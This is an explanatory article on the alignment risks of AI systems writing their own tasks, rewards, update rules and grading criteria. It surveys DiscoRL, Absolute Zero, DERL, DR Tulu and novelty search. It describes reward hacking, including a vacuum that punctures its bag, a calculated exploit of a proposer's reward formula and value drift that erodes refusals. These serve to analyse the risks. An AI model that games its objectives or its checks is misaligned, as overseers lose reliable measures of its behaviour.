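# Alignment risks of letting AI systems generate their own training objectives

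## What does it mean for an AI system to set its own training objective?

A training objective is the quantity that training pushes a machine-learning system to increase or decrease. Training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, and the objective determines which adjustments count as improvements. People have usually chosen the objective. For example, a programmer decides that a chess program earns a point for a win, or that an image classifier should mislabel fewer photographs. Some recent AI systems, however, produce part of the objective themselves. A language model may invent the problems on which it then practises, or write the program that scores a simulated robot. Such an objective is called self-generated, even if the system supplies only one part and people supply the others.

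Letting an AI system set its own training objective is a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, because the objective is one of the main ways designers put their intentions into a system. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed handing as much of the design work as possible to an "AI-generating algorithm", which would learn architectures, learning algorithms and training environments that people now design. Clune thought this was more likely than not the fastest path to general AI, but conceded that people would have less control over the process than over a machine they build piece by piece, and that the resulting AI would be less likely to share their values.

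### Reward, loss and the two loops

The field's stock example is a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used a fictional office cleaner to illustrate how accidents happen. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) used a household robot to explain reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The household robot receives positive reward for actions that bring a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The rule that computes these numbers, often a short piece of code, is the reward function. The robot learns a policy, a mapping from what it senses to what it does next.

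The training objective is then the total reward that the policy can expect over an episode, say one evening's cleaning:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over many episodes, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9, a point received ten steps from now counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 of a point.

The reward scores behaviour, whereas the loss is the quantity that the learning algorithm reduces when it changes the parameters. The loss depends on both the rewards and the agent's predictions. Suppose the robot predicts 0.2 points from gripping the mug by its handle and then receives 1. A common loss is the squared error, here 0.64, which the next parameter update reduces. Other terms in the loss make an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted. Two laboratories could therefore use the same reward but different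 losses and get different results, with one robot never learning to hold a mug.

Everything described so far happens in the inner loop, which trains an agent on its current objective. The outer loop changes that objective based on how the trained agents behave. An engineer who sees the robot smash crockery, raises the penalty for breakage and trains it again is running an outer loop by hand. Automating the outer loop requires a standard for comparing inner objectives, called the meta-objective.

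*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual form of the meta-objective. For the robot, this would mean placing it in many different houses for H evenings each, adding up its returns from every evening after the first K, and averaging over the houses. If K is zero, every broken mug counts. If K is five, the outer loop can favour robots that experiment roughly for the first five evenings, because returns from those evenings are not counted. Changing K can therefore change how the robot treats the crockery, even though the penalty for breakage stays the same. Beck and colleagues also point out that learning the algorithm shifts human effort to the training environments and the form that the learned parts may take, rather than removing it.

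### Four things a system can generate

The phrase "sets its own objective" covers several arrangements that carry different risks. In one, the system generates the tasks it trains on, while people control how each attempt is scored. A robot, for example, could invent its own chores, such as stacking plates or clearing a table with one arm. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a language model that proposes and solves coding problems. Its verifier, the checker that decides whether an answer is correct, is a program that runs the code.

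The AI system may generate the scores, in which case the robot, or a language model attached to it, writes the code that awards points for a clean sink. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) had language models write reward functions for simulated control tasks. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes the same arrangement for humanoid robots.

A system may also generate the rule that turns scores into updates. The robot would still get its point for the mug from a reward function that people wrote, but a learned procedure would determine how that point changes the robot. In work by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a neural network that an outer loop had tuned on the experience of many agents replaced the hand-written loss.

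Finally, an AI system can judge which tasks are worth pursuing. Of ten thousand chores that the robot could learn this week, most are dull variants of chores it already knows, such as moving the mug slightly further to the left. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on vast amounts of human-made data, to pick out the tasks that people would find interesting. A system can also generate tasks without making this judgement itself. Zhao and colleagues let the model propose tasks but rated the proposals with their own formula. The formula gives a score of zero to problems that the model always or never solves, and gives other problems a higher score the more often the model fails them.

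| Part of training | In the robot's case | Who sets it in ordinary reinforcement learning | Who sets it in a self-generating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which chores it practises | People choose or build them | The system proposes them |
| Scores | How many points a clean sink earns | People write the reward function | The system writes the reward function or grades the result |
| Update rule | How a point changes later behaviour | People write the loss | An outer loop learns the loss |
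| Judgement of worth | Which chores deserve practice next | People plan the curriculum or write a formula for it | A model ranks the candidates |

A system need not fill the whole right-hand column, and researchers' terms do not always show how much of it a system fills. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that generate their own goals, called autotelic from the Greek for "self" and "end". The survey distinguishes between representing a goal, selecting one and measuring progress towards it. An agent counts as autotelic if it selects its goals, even if people supplied the list of goals and the reward for each. Whether an existing agent qualifies can also depend on where the boundary of the agent is drawn. The survey's example is Agent57, whose software picks a mixture of two rewards at the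 start of each training episode. Agent57 sets its own goals only if the picking mechanism is counted as part of the agent. The program is the same either way, so for questions of safety it is better to ask who or what decides in each row.

The judgement of worth is closely tied to open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term formally and also borrows a phrase from the researcher Lisa Soros, that the observer is "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". The paper gives a television as a counterexample. If it shows random static, nothing is new once the viewer has learned the pattern of the noise. If it keeps jumping to unrelated channels, each channel is new, but watching the earlier ones doesn't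 help with the next. A robot would be open-ended to its owner if its chores kept growing out of its earlier chores and kept surprising the owner in ways the owner could afterwards follow.

### Choosing subgoals is something else

A robot that has to clean a kitchen may decide to clear the table before fetching the mop. It has chosen its own goals in an everyday sense, but it has not changed its training objective. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) reviews hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which agents break long tasks into subtasks, sometimes ones they discover themselves. Subtasks help an agent explore, trace a result back to the decision that caused it, and reuse a skill elsewhere. In the basic case, the subtasks serve a reward that the agent did not choose.

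A subgoal guides what the robot does this evening, whereas a self-generated objective determines which behaviour training will strengthen. Klissarov and colleagues note that a poor breakdown of the task can slow learning or leave the agent with a worse policy, and this damage appears as a lower score on the original reward. If the robot had instead rewritten its reward function to give a point for every surface wiped, wiping one table forty times would earn forty points, and no number in the training run would show a failure.

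The distinction between choosing a subgoal and setting a training objective is sometimes unclear. Some hierarchical methods train a separate skill by rewarding the agent for reaching a subgoal. If the agent supplied the subgoal, the skill's objective is self-generated, although the reward for the whole task can still determine whether the agent keeps using the skill.

### Where intentions and behaviour come apart

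Objectives that people write already go wrong. One way they do is most commonly called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a robotic vacuum, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt over and over. Reward hacking differs from a side effect, in which the robot does clean the room but knocks over a vase on the way, because the direct route is quicker and the reward function has no term for vases.

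One can describe both failures as a mismatch between what the designers wanted and what their code rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish a third level, which is needed once learning agents have dispositions of their own.

The ideal objective is what the designers want, including safety, whether or not they have written it down. For the robot, this might be a clean house with nothing broken and no belongings thrown away. The explicit incentives are the optimisation pressure that the designers' algorithm actually applies, such as a point for each object removed from the floor. The agent incentives are what the trained agent comes to pursue. If every bin in the training houses were white, the robot might learn to pursue putting objects into white containers. It would score perfectly in those houses, but in a house with a white laundry basket it could put rubbish in with the laundry.

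Their main example is human evolution. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, and humans evolved proxies for it, such as hunger and sexual desire. When food is plentiful, hunger contributes to obesity, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

In conventional machine learning, the explicit incentive nearly matches the ideal objective. Designers who want an accurate classifier, for example, reward accuracy. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that in open-ended search the incentive is closer to a speculative guess about what pressure will eventually produce something good. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets conditions but does not specify products. Self-generated objectives can add more steps between what the designers want and what the system learns, and a mistake can enter at each step. For example, designers might choose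 only a meta-objective, such as a rule for keeping and discarding reward functions. The system then writes the reward functions, and a robot learns from them.

Unlike many alignment researchers, Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard every divergence from the original objective as a fault. Love, justice and intellectual life would be waste in a process that ruthlessly maximised reproduction, so on their account nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans having escaped evolution's explicit incentive. Perhaps, then, people should sometimes want agents to outgrow the objective that produced them. But the human example is chosen because it turned out well. Nothing in the pressure to reproduce ensured that humans would depart from it in a good direction, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether agents from an artificial search would arrive at values like human ones.

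### Three concerns

Specification control is the designers' ability to make the explicit incentives match the ideal objective. People who write a reward function by hand often get it wrong, but they choose it and can correct it if, for example, a cleaning robot starts hiding clutter under the table. If the system writes the reward, designers can influence it only through what they still set, such as the meta-objective. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies the main alignment risk as a system selecting the objectives that guide its own search and optimising a proxy that only partly represents what people require.

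Auditability is how much an inspector can establish about the incentives actually at work in the algorithm or the agent. It depends a good deal on which part the system generates. An engineer can read a twenty-line reward function in Python, even if a model wrote it, and may discover that it rewards the wrong thing. A loss that consists of a neural network's weights can't be read this way, even when people wrote and approve of the reward it serves. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that small early differences in an open-ended process can cascade, so investigators may be unable to rerun it and trace where a behaviour came from. Clune expected AI-generating algorithms to produce a very large black box, but thought hand-designed networks might become so inscrutable that the difference would hardly matter.

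Value stability concerns how far later explicit incentives pull the agent incentives away from the values that earlier training instilled. It would be in question if the robot learned in training to leave vases alone, then spent a month practising on objectives it generated, none of which mentions vases. In Sheth and colleagues' version of the problem, an inspector certifies a system's output because its expected misalignment is below some threshold ε, but the system keeps changing and the expected misalignment of a later output exceeds ε. There is some evidence of such drift in language-model agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) reports that training an agent on data it generated can erode its safety training, to the point where it carries out harmful instructions it used to refuse. This does not settle whether a self-written reward or a learned loss would have the same effect.

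## How do today's systems write their own objectives, and what stays fixed?

Working systems now generate three of the four parts of an objective: the update rule, the tasks and the scores. Each system needs a signal of whether what it generated was good. In the systems described here, people chose the source of that signal, and the source stayed fixed during training while other parts changed.

### Learned update rules

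Researchers have mostly developed update rules by hand, through years of trial and error. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to serve as the rule. Newer systems have surpassed their rule, Learned Policy Gradient, but it is simple enough to show how the method works.

For each situation, the agent outputs a probability for every action and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. In a hand-written algorithm, the second output would usually be a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. Here the learned rule, a separate network, determines what the 30 numbers should track. It reads a stretch of the agent's experience from the last step to the first. At each step it receives the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to the action it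 took, and the agent's 30 numbers for the current and next situations. It outputs how far to raise or lower the probability of that action, and what the 30 numbers should have been. The rule never receives the agent's observations or its list of possible actions, so researchers can move it from a maze to a video game without rebuilding it.

Call the agent's parameters θ and the rule's parameters η. The outer loop looks for the η that gives agents the highest return G at the end of their training, averaged over many environments and many randomly initialised agents. It does this by following the meta-gradient, the slope of the final return with respect to η. If θ_N stands for the agent after N updates, the chain rule splits the slope into two factors:

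∂G/∂η = (∂θ_N/∂η) × (∂G/∂θ_N)

The left-hand factor measures how a small change to the rule would have changed the trained agent, and the other measures how that difference would have affected the agent's return.

Suppose the kitchen robot has a single parameter, its grip strength θ, and its return is 1 − (θ − 1)², which is highest at a grip of 1. The robot starts at 0, and the rule adds η to the grip after a dropped mug. With η at 0.1, one update produces a grip of 0.1, where the slope of the return is 1.8. A small increase in η would raise the grip by the same amount, so the meta-gradient is also 1.8 and the outer loop increases η. With η at 1.5, the robot grips too hard and starts crushing mugs. The slope there is −1, so the outer loop reduces η. A real rule has many parameters and acts through a long series of updates. Differentiating through all of them quickly exhausts memory, so the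 2020 experiment used a short window of updates at a time.

The training environments were tiny. Most were grid worlds in which an agent collects objects worth 1 or −1, and the rest were chains of choices in which the first choice determines a reward given only at the end. The learned rule beat A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, on most of them. Agents that learned with the finished rule then exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games, although the rule had been trained on nothing like a video game. A2C was still better on Atari overall. The 30 numbers contained enough information to reconstruct something close to an ordinary value function, so the outer loop had reproduced an idea that people already had. The learned rule's predictions settled in tests, but there is no guarantee that they always will, whereas the classical algorithms provably settle on the right values in simple settings.

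Oh and colleagues scaled the method up in DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025. The agent now makes more predictions without a preset meaning, and the rule, called the meta-network, outputs a target for each prediction and for the policy. Training moves the agent's outputs towards those targets. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the earliest agents learn almost nothing. Many agents, each playing its own game, share the same meta-network, and the meta-gradient from their results adjusts its parameters. The team also made every part of the process deterministic so they could rerun it exactly. That removes one obstacle to auditing but does not make the meta-network's parameters easier to read.

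This produced two rules. Disco57 was learned from 57 Atari games, and Disco103 from the same games plus ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of reading notes on the *Nature* paper, discovering Disco57 took 128 agents running on 1,024 of Google's TPU chip cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 took 206 agents on 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Disco57 reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published hand-designed rule. Atari scores are usually scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. Disco57 also beat the published methods on ProcGen, which was not used to discover it, and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack,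 an intricate dungeon game. Disco103 matched Disco57 on Atari and did better on everything else, reaching human level in the survival game Crafter.

The broader set of games therefore produced the better rule, which is the strongest evidence for scaling this approach. Outsiders who used the released Disco103 rule elsewhere got mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) ran it with small agents on six human-designed tasks, including four Atari games in which the agent read the console's memory instead of the screen. DQN, a hand-written algorithm from 2015, scored higher on four of the six. Each agent trained for only 4 million decisions, far fewer than in the original Atari tests, so these results are weak evidence of how the two algorithms would compare after longer training.

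In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested the learned rule Disco103 with partners that were also learning, a condition absent from its discovery process. In short runs of a navigation task, teams using the rule gained 1.07 points. But when Luo and Li put the trained agent back with its original, untrained partner, it did 0.12 points worse than before training, so its own skill had not produced the team's gain. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a hand-written algorithm for teams. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their usual partner but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. A learned rule can evidently work in conditions its outer loop never sampled, but the discovery process does not guarantee that it will.

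DiscoRL learns what the agent should predict and how to change the agent. People still design the games and their scoring, the agent's architecture, the measure of distance between outputs and targets, and the method for computing the meta-gradient. The learned rule takes the reward as an input, so if someone rewards a robot for smashing mugs, the rule should help it learn to smash mugs. A learned update rule on its own therefore leaves people free to choose the reward, although it may change what an agent learns while pursuing that reward.

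Gaspard tried to remove the human-made games as well. In GREMLIN, the games are made of random neural networks. One network determines how a state of 32 numbers changes after each of four actions. Another picks a favoured action in each state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it takes a different one. A third scores the resulting state between −0.5 and 0.5. These games don't represent any task that a person wants done. After training on sixteen of them, the learned rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six human-designed tasks, but it scored below DQN on all six of those tasks. A person still wrote the reward template, set the ranges for the random draws, and kept only those games in which a standard algorithm could learn to beat simple repeated actions.

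### Tasks that a model sets itself

Absolute Zero keeps the update rule fixed and has a language model generate the tasks. Zhao and colleagues used a single model as both proposer and solver, so training in one role also changes the other. Each task is built from a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The solver must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

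To propose a task, the model is shown a few of its own earlier tasks, is told to produce something different, and writes a new program and input. For program-writing tasks, it instead takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a short description. The process began from one example, a program that returns its input.

Python then runs the proposed program. The task is kept if the program runs without an error and returns a value, uses no packages from a list of those that could damage the machine, and gives the same output when run twice. Python's output, rather than an answer written by the model, serves as the answer key.

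Next the model tries to solve the surviving tasks, and Python checks the answers. When the missing part is an input, any input that produces the right output counts. When the missing part is a program, the solver sees only half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half, which makes it harder to pass by listing special cases. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but properly formatted one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

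The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate over repeated tries, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. For example, if the solver tries a task eight times and never succeeds, the proposer gets 0, because the solver would learn nothing from the task. Two successes give s = 0.25 and a reward of 0.75, while eight successes give a reward of 0. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds once.

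Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, and its purpose is to estimate how much the solver would improve by practising the task. But the success rate can't distinguish a hard task from a lottery. Suppose the solver has probability q of getting a task right on each try, independently of its other tries. Over n tries, 1 − s averages 1 − q, and the formula withholds a payment of 1 whenever every try fails, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The proposer's expected reward is therefore

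(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight tries, the expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when q is roughly 0.26. A program could come very close to that maximum by putting a number through a thousand rounds of scrambling arithmetic and returning one of four letters. A model that cannot follow the arithmetic would guess correctly one time in four, which also gives an expected reward of about 0.65. The program is deterministic and would pass the checks on errors, packages and repeatability. Such programs would resemble the television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels, because practice on one does not help with the next. This example is calculated from the formula and is not an experimental finding.

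The damage from such tasks would depend on how many the proposer wrote. Every valid task enters the stock of practice problems, even one that earned the proposer no reward, so the reward formula affects the stock only by shaping what the model learns to propose later.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code, Absolute Zero raised the average score on coding benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6 and on mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1. The combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. The mathematics gain is more surprising because the model had practised only on code. Reinforcement learning on human-curated coding problems had raised the mathematics scores of comparable models by an average of 0.65 points. The overall gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2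 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from an existing method that used human data. It also sometimes produced worrying chains of reasoning, which bear on whether a model's earlier values survive the training.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of the benefit came from learning to propose tasks, using a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model. When they prompted the proposer as usual but stopped training it, the overall average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Showing the proposer a fixed prompt in place of its earlier tasks lowered the average by 3.0 points, and restricting it to a single type of task lowered it by 3.5. So most of the benefit came from a varied supply of checkable problems. The system also learned to choose tasks of the right difficulty, the part of the objective it was trained to optimise, but this added relatively little.

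People still fixed the three types of task, the prompts, the list of forbidden packages, the update rule, both reward formulas and, most importantly, the use of Python to check correctness. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle describes only this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Some other systems replace the outside checker with the model's own votes or confidence, which removes the protection that Python gives here.

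### Reward formulas written by a language model

Many goals have no test equivalent to running code. A robot's designers may be able to recognize success, but if they reward only success, an untrained robot learns nothing because it never succeeds. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, and these are the rewards prone to hacking.

In 2023 several systems had language models write reward functions, and the standard example is Eureka. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes how Eureka gave a model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and the model wrote a reward function in code. After a robot had trained on this function, the model received a summary of the training statistics and wrote improved versions. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. However, the language model itself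 did not change, and it learned nothing from one project that would help with the next.

In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) also train the model that writes the reward. In their system, DERL, a small language model of half a billion parameters writes a reward formula, and a separate, larger model trains on it. The small model combines a few ready-made signals, or primitives, using weights and arithmetic, rather than writing arbitrary code. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, one primitive, g₁, records whether the task succeeded. The other three, g₂, g₃ and g₄, average a rule-based score for the steps in the first, middle and last thirds of the attempt, respectively.

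One formula the paper works through is g₁ + g₂ × (g₃/2) − g₄/3. Suppose an attempt succeeds in six steps, and the steps score 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then g₁ is 1, g₂ is 0.5, g₃ is 1 and g₄ is 0, so the reward is 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. If the last two steps had also scored 1, the reward would have dropped to about 0.92. The formula thus penalises an agent for good steps near the end. The minus sign that causes this is easy to find, but the reason for it can't be read from the formula.

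The writer is also trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes a batch of formulas, typically eight, and each formula is used to train a separate copy of the larger model. DERL measures how often each copy succeeds on held-out validation tasks. The writer's reward for a formula is that success rate minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. If a batch averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a formula whose model succeeds 70% of the time scores 2, and training makes the writer more likely to produce similar formulas. Unlike DiscoRL, DERL doesn't differentiate through the inner training. It uses only the final success rates, but each update to the writer requires a complete training run for every formula in the batch.

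The household results show what this buys. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that a model of 1.5 billion parameters completed.

| Reward used in training | Familiar tasks, new layouts | Familiar tasks, new objects | Task types never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 71.1 | 29.7 |
| Plain average of the four primitives | 88.1 | 85.4 | 30.5 |
| Best earlier hand-designed reward | 89.1 | 87.9 | 56.3 |
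| One DERL formula | 91.0 | 89.1 | 65.0 |
| A new DERL formula for each round of training | 91.8 | 88.3 | 76.4 |

DERL outperforms the hand-designed reward on unfamiliar tasks but barely improves on it for familiar ones. The gains were small in mathematics, where checking the final answer already gives a reliable reward. A model trained on the MATH benchmark and rewarded only for correct answers scored 59.1%, compared with 60.9% with DERL.

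Training the writer helped. On grade-school word problems, the best formula from the trained writer led to a score of 79.2%. Formulas from GPT-4o, a far larger model that was given the earlier scores but was not trained on them, led to 77.2%, and random search to 76.5%.

Cheng and colleagues also deliberately reversed the sign of one primitive, the signal for correct formatting, so that it penalised what it should have rewarded. The writer learned to give that signal a negative weight, which restored its proper direction. The outer loop could correct this human-made error because the validation score was still right. If the validation score had contained the same error, the writer would have learned to optimise for it, and no other number in the system would have revealed the problem.

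The system writing the objective controls which primitives count, how much each counts, and how they are combined. People define the primitives and the permitted arithmetic, choose the validation tasks, and decide what success on them means.

### Rubrics that change during training

There may be no success check for a long written answer. A good report on a medical question has to be accurate, complete, relevant and properly sourced, and a list of requirements written in advance will miss things. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) handle this with rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) that one language model rewrites while another trains on them. They used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations.

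Before training, GPT-4.1 searches for material on each question and writes a starting set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. During training, the 8-billion-parameter model writes several answers to the same question. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds criteria for strengths the list misses and for bad habits that have appeared. One such habit was copying passages word for word from sources, which made the citations look precise. A criterion with a negative weight can penalise this copying.

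A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores how well an answer meets each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric might give a weight of 2 to citing the main clinical trial, 1 to explaining side effects and −1 to copying text. An answer that cites the trial, partly explains the side effects and copies text earns (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5. Without the copying, it would earn about 0.83.

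To keep the list from growing forever, after each batch the system discards any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and keeps those that separate the answers most. This makes sense for learning, because a criterion that every answer meets doesn't help training favor one answer over another. But it can also remove requirements that should always hold. The system would discard a criterion against recommending a dangerous dose as soon as every answer in a batch complied. If the model later began to recommend such doses, GPT-4.1 would have to detect the problem and write the criterion again. The system never removes the starting criteria, so a designer could put permanent rules there.

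DR Tulu averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks for long research answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9, and the best earlier open model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 50.0. The benchmarks use criteria that people wrote or checked, so the model was not simply satisfying its own rubrics. However, the 11.7-point gain reflects all of the reinforcement learning, and how much came from letting the rubrics change is unclear.

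Here the trained model influences its own objective indirectly. Another company's model uses its answers to write new criteria, and a third model applies them. Shao and colleagues chose both models, the prompt for writing criteria and the rule for discarding them. They also added separate rewards for correct formatting, searching and good citations.

### What people still fix

| System | What it generates | What its success is measured by | Other parts that people set |
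|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | Update rule and the meaning of the agent's predictions | Return in human-made games | Agent architecture, form of the update, meta-gradient method |
| GREMLIN | Update rule | Return in randomly generated games | Reward template, ranges for the random draws, screening test |
| Absolute Zero | Tasks | Python's output and a formula based on the success rate | Task types, prompts, forbidden packages, update rule |
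| DERL | Reward formula | Success rate on validation tasks | Primitives, permitted arithmetic, update rule |
| DR Tulu | Grading criteria | Scores from a fixed judge model | Rubric writer, rule for discarding criteria, extra rewards |

Every system in the table keeps something fixed, including its measure of success. This isn't clear from the label "self-improving". *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include systems that rely on outside teachers, checkers and reward models, as long as the loop runs without continuing human supervision.

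The fixed parts also differ in how well people understand them. Python follows published rules, so a programmer can work out in advance what it will accept. DR Tulu's judge is fixed only in the sense that its parameters do not change. Nobody wrote down what it rewards, and the model in training may find answers that the judge scores too highly. Keeping a part constant gives training a stable target, which helps if the part is right, but it also gives the model time to exploit any errors in that part.

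A more ambitious design would let the system change the process that improves it. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this process the improver, which covers how a system proposes changes, evaluates them, and decides which to keep. They reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that also improve the improver, and caution that a system can keep producing better agents while its update strategy stays fixed. DERL takes a small step toward improving the improver, since the model that proposes rewards gets better at proposing them. Luo and Li took another small step by training Disco103 further over several agent lifetimes, though they froze each resulting rule before testing it on new tasks.

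Of the parts that stay fixed, the measure of success would be the most consequential to let a model control. Zhao and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a model might learn the step that turns its proposals into problems with verified answers. A model that controlled that step could influence which of its answers count as correct.

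## Does open-ended progress need self-generated objectives?

People supply the measure of success for every system described so far. Advocates of self-generated objectives think this works only for near-term goals. People can say what it means for a household robot to succeed, and train it until it does. For a more distant goal such as general intelligence, the advocates think no measure that people could write today would guide a learning system through every stage, so the system would have to keep producing new objectives. If they are right, anyone who wants progress toward general intelligence has to accept the risks of self-generated objectives, but if such objectives are merely useful, developers can ask in each case whether the gain is worth the loss of control.

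### Clune's three pillars

The three "pillars" of Clune's approach are architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. An architecture is the pattern in which a network's artificial neurons connect, and an environment includes the reward function that defines success in it. Clune thought generating environments was the hardest and least studied of the three.

The argument for automating all this draws on the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers spent years designing edge and texture detectors by hand. From about 2012, networks that learned their own features from data outperformed those detectors and transferred more easily to new tasks. Clune expected learned parts to replace hand-made ones in the rest of the training process too. He added that evolution produced general intelligence from a simple procedure, so this kind of approach can work, although evolution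 needed a vast amount of computation.

A fixed environment limits what an agent can learn. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. This produced superhuman Go players. But as Clune points out, no amount of self-play at Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry, because the board and the rules never change. A general learner would need a long series of different worlds, in an order suited to what it can already do. Clune bets that people will find it easier to discover general principles for making good environments than to build the environments one at a time.

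### How a fixed target can fail

The obvious alternative is to train towards a high score on a test of general intelligence. Clune gives two reasons to expect this to fail, even if people could agree on a test.

One problem is that the test gives no signal far from the goal. Clune borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. No bacterium does better than any other, so the selection is random. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill requires ten changes to a system, and a random mutation has a one in a hundred chance of supplying each. If the score rises after every change, the search needs about 1,000 tries. If the score stays at zero until all ten changes occur together, it needs about 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion.

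The other problem is deception. A score is deceptive, in the technical sense used here, if always moving to increase it leads to a dead end. In the kitchen, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the sink might press itself against a glass partition, because walking round to the door would first take it further away. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims that, in general, a more ambitious objective gives search less information about which way to go.

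Clune also uses examples from the history of technology, such as the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Engineers rewarded for heating food ever faster would probably not have invented it. Such examples are traced back from successes, so they don't show how often undirected research fails or how often a direct attempt succeeds.

Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, chose which images should have offspring, and over many generations one line of images produced a picture of a skull. Stanley then ran an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded images for resembling that skull. The results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. The skull's ancestors hadn't looked like skulls, so an algorithm that selected for resemblance rejected images like them. Visitors had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons.

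### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested what happens when search ignores the goal. A small neural network had to steer a simulated robot through a maze within a time limit, using six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of these networks and gave the highest scorers more offspring.

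In the ordinary version, a robot's score was its closeness to the goal when time ran out. The alternative, novelty search, scored a robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's finishing point, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 7, the robot scores 4. The goal does not appear in the formula. A third version gave every robot a random score.

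| Maze | Scored by closeness to goal | Scored by novelty | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it, in 56,334 attempts on average | 40 of 40, in 18,274 attempts | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40, in 35,109 attempts | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, some dead ends lay close to the goal. Robots scored by closeness to the goal crowded into them, since leaving meant a lower score, and this search did no better than one with random scores. Novelty search also filled the dead ends, but robots soon got no score for finishing there, and the only new places left were further along the route to the goal.

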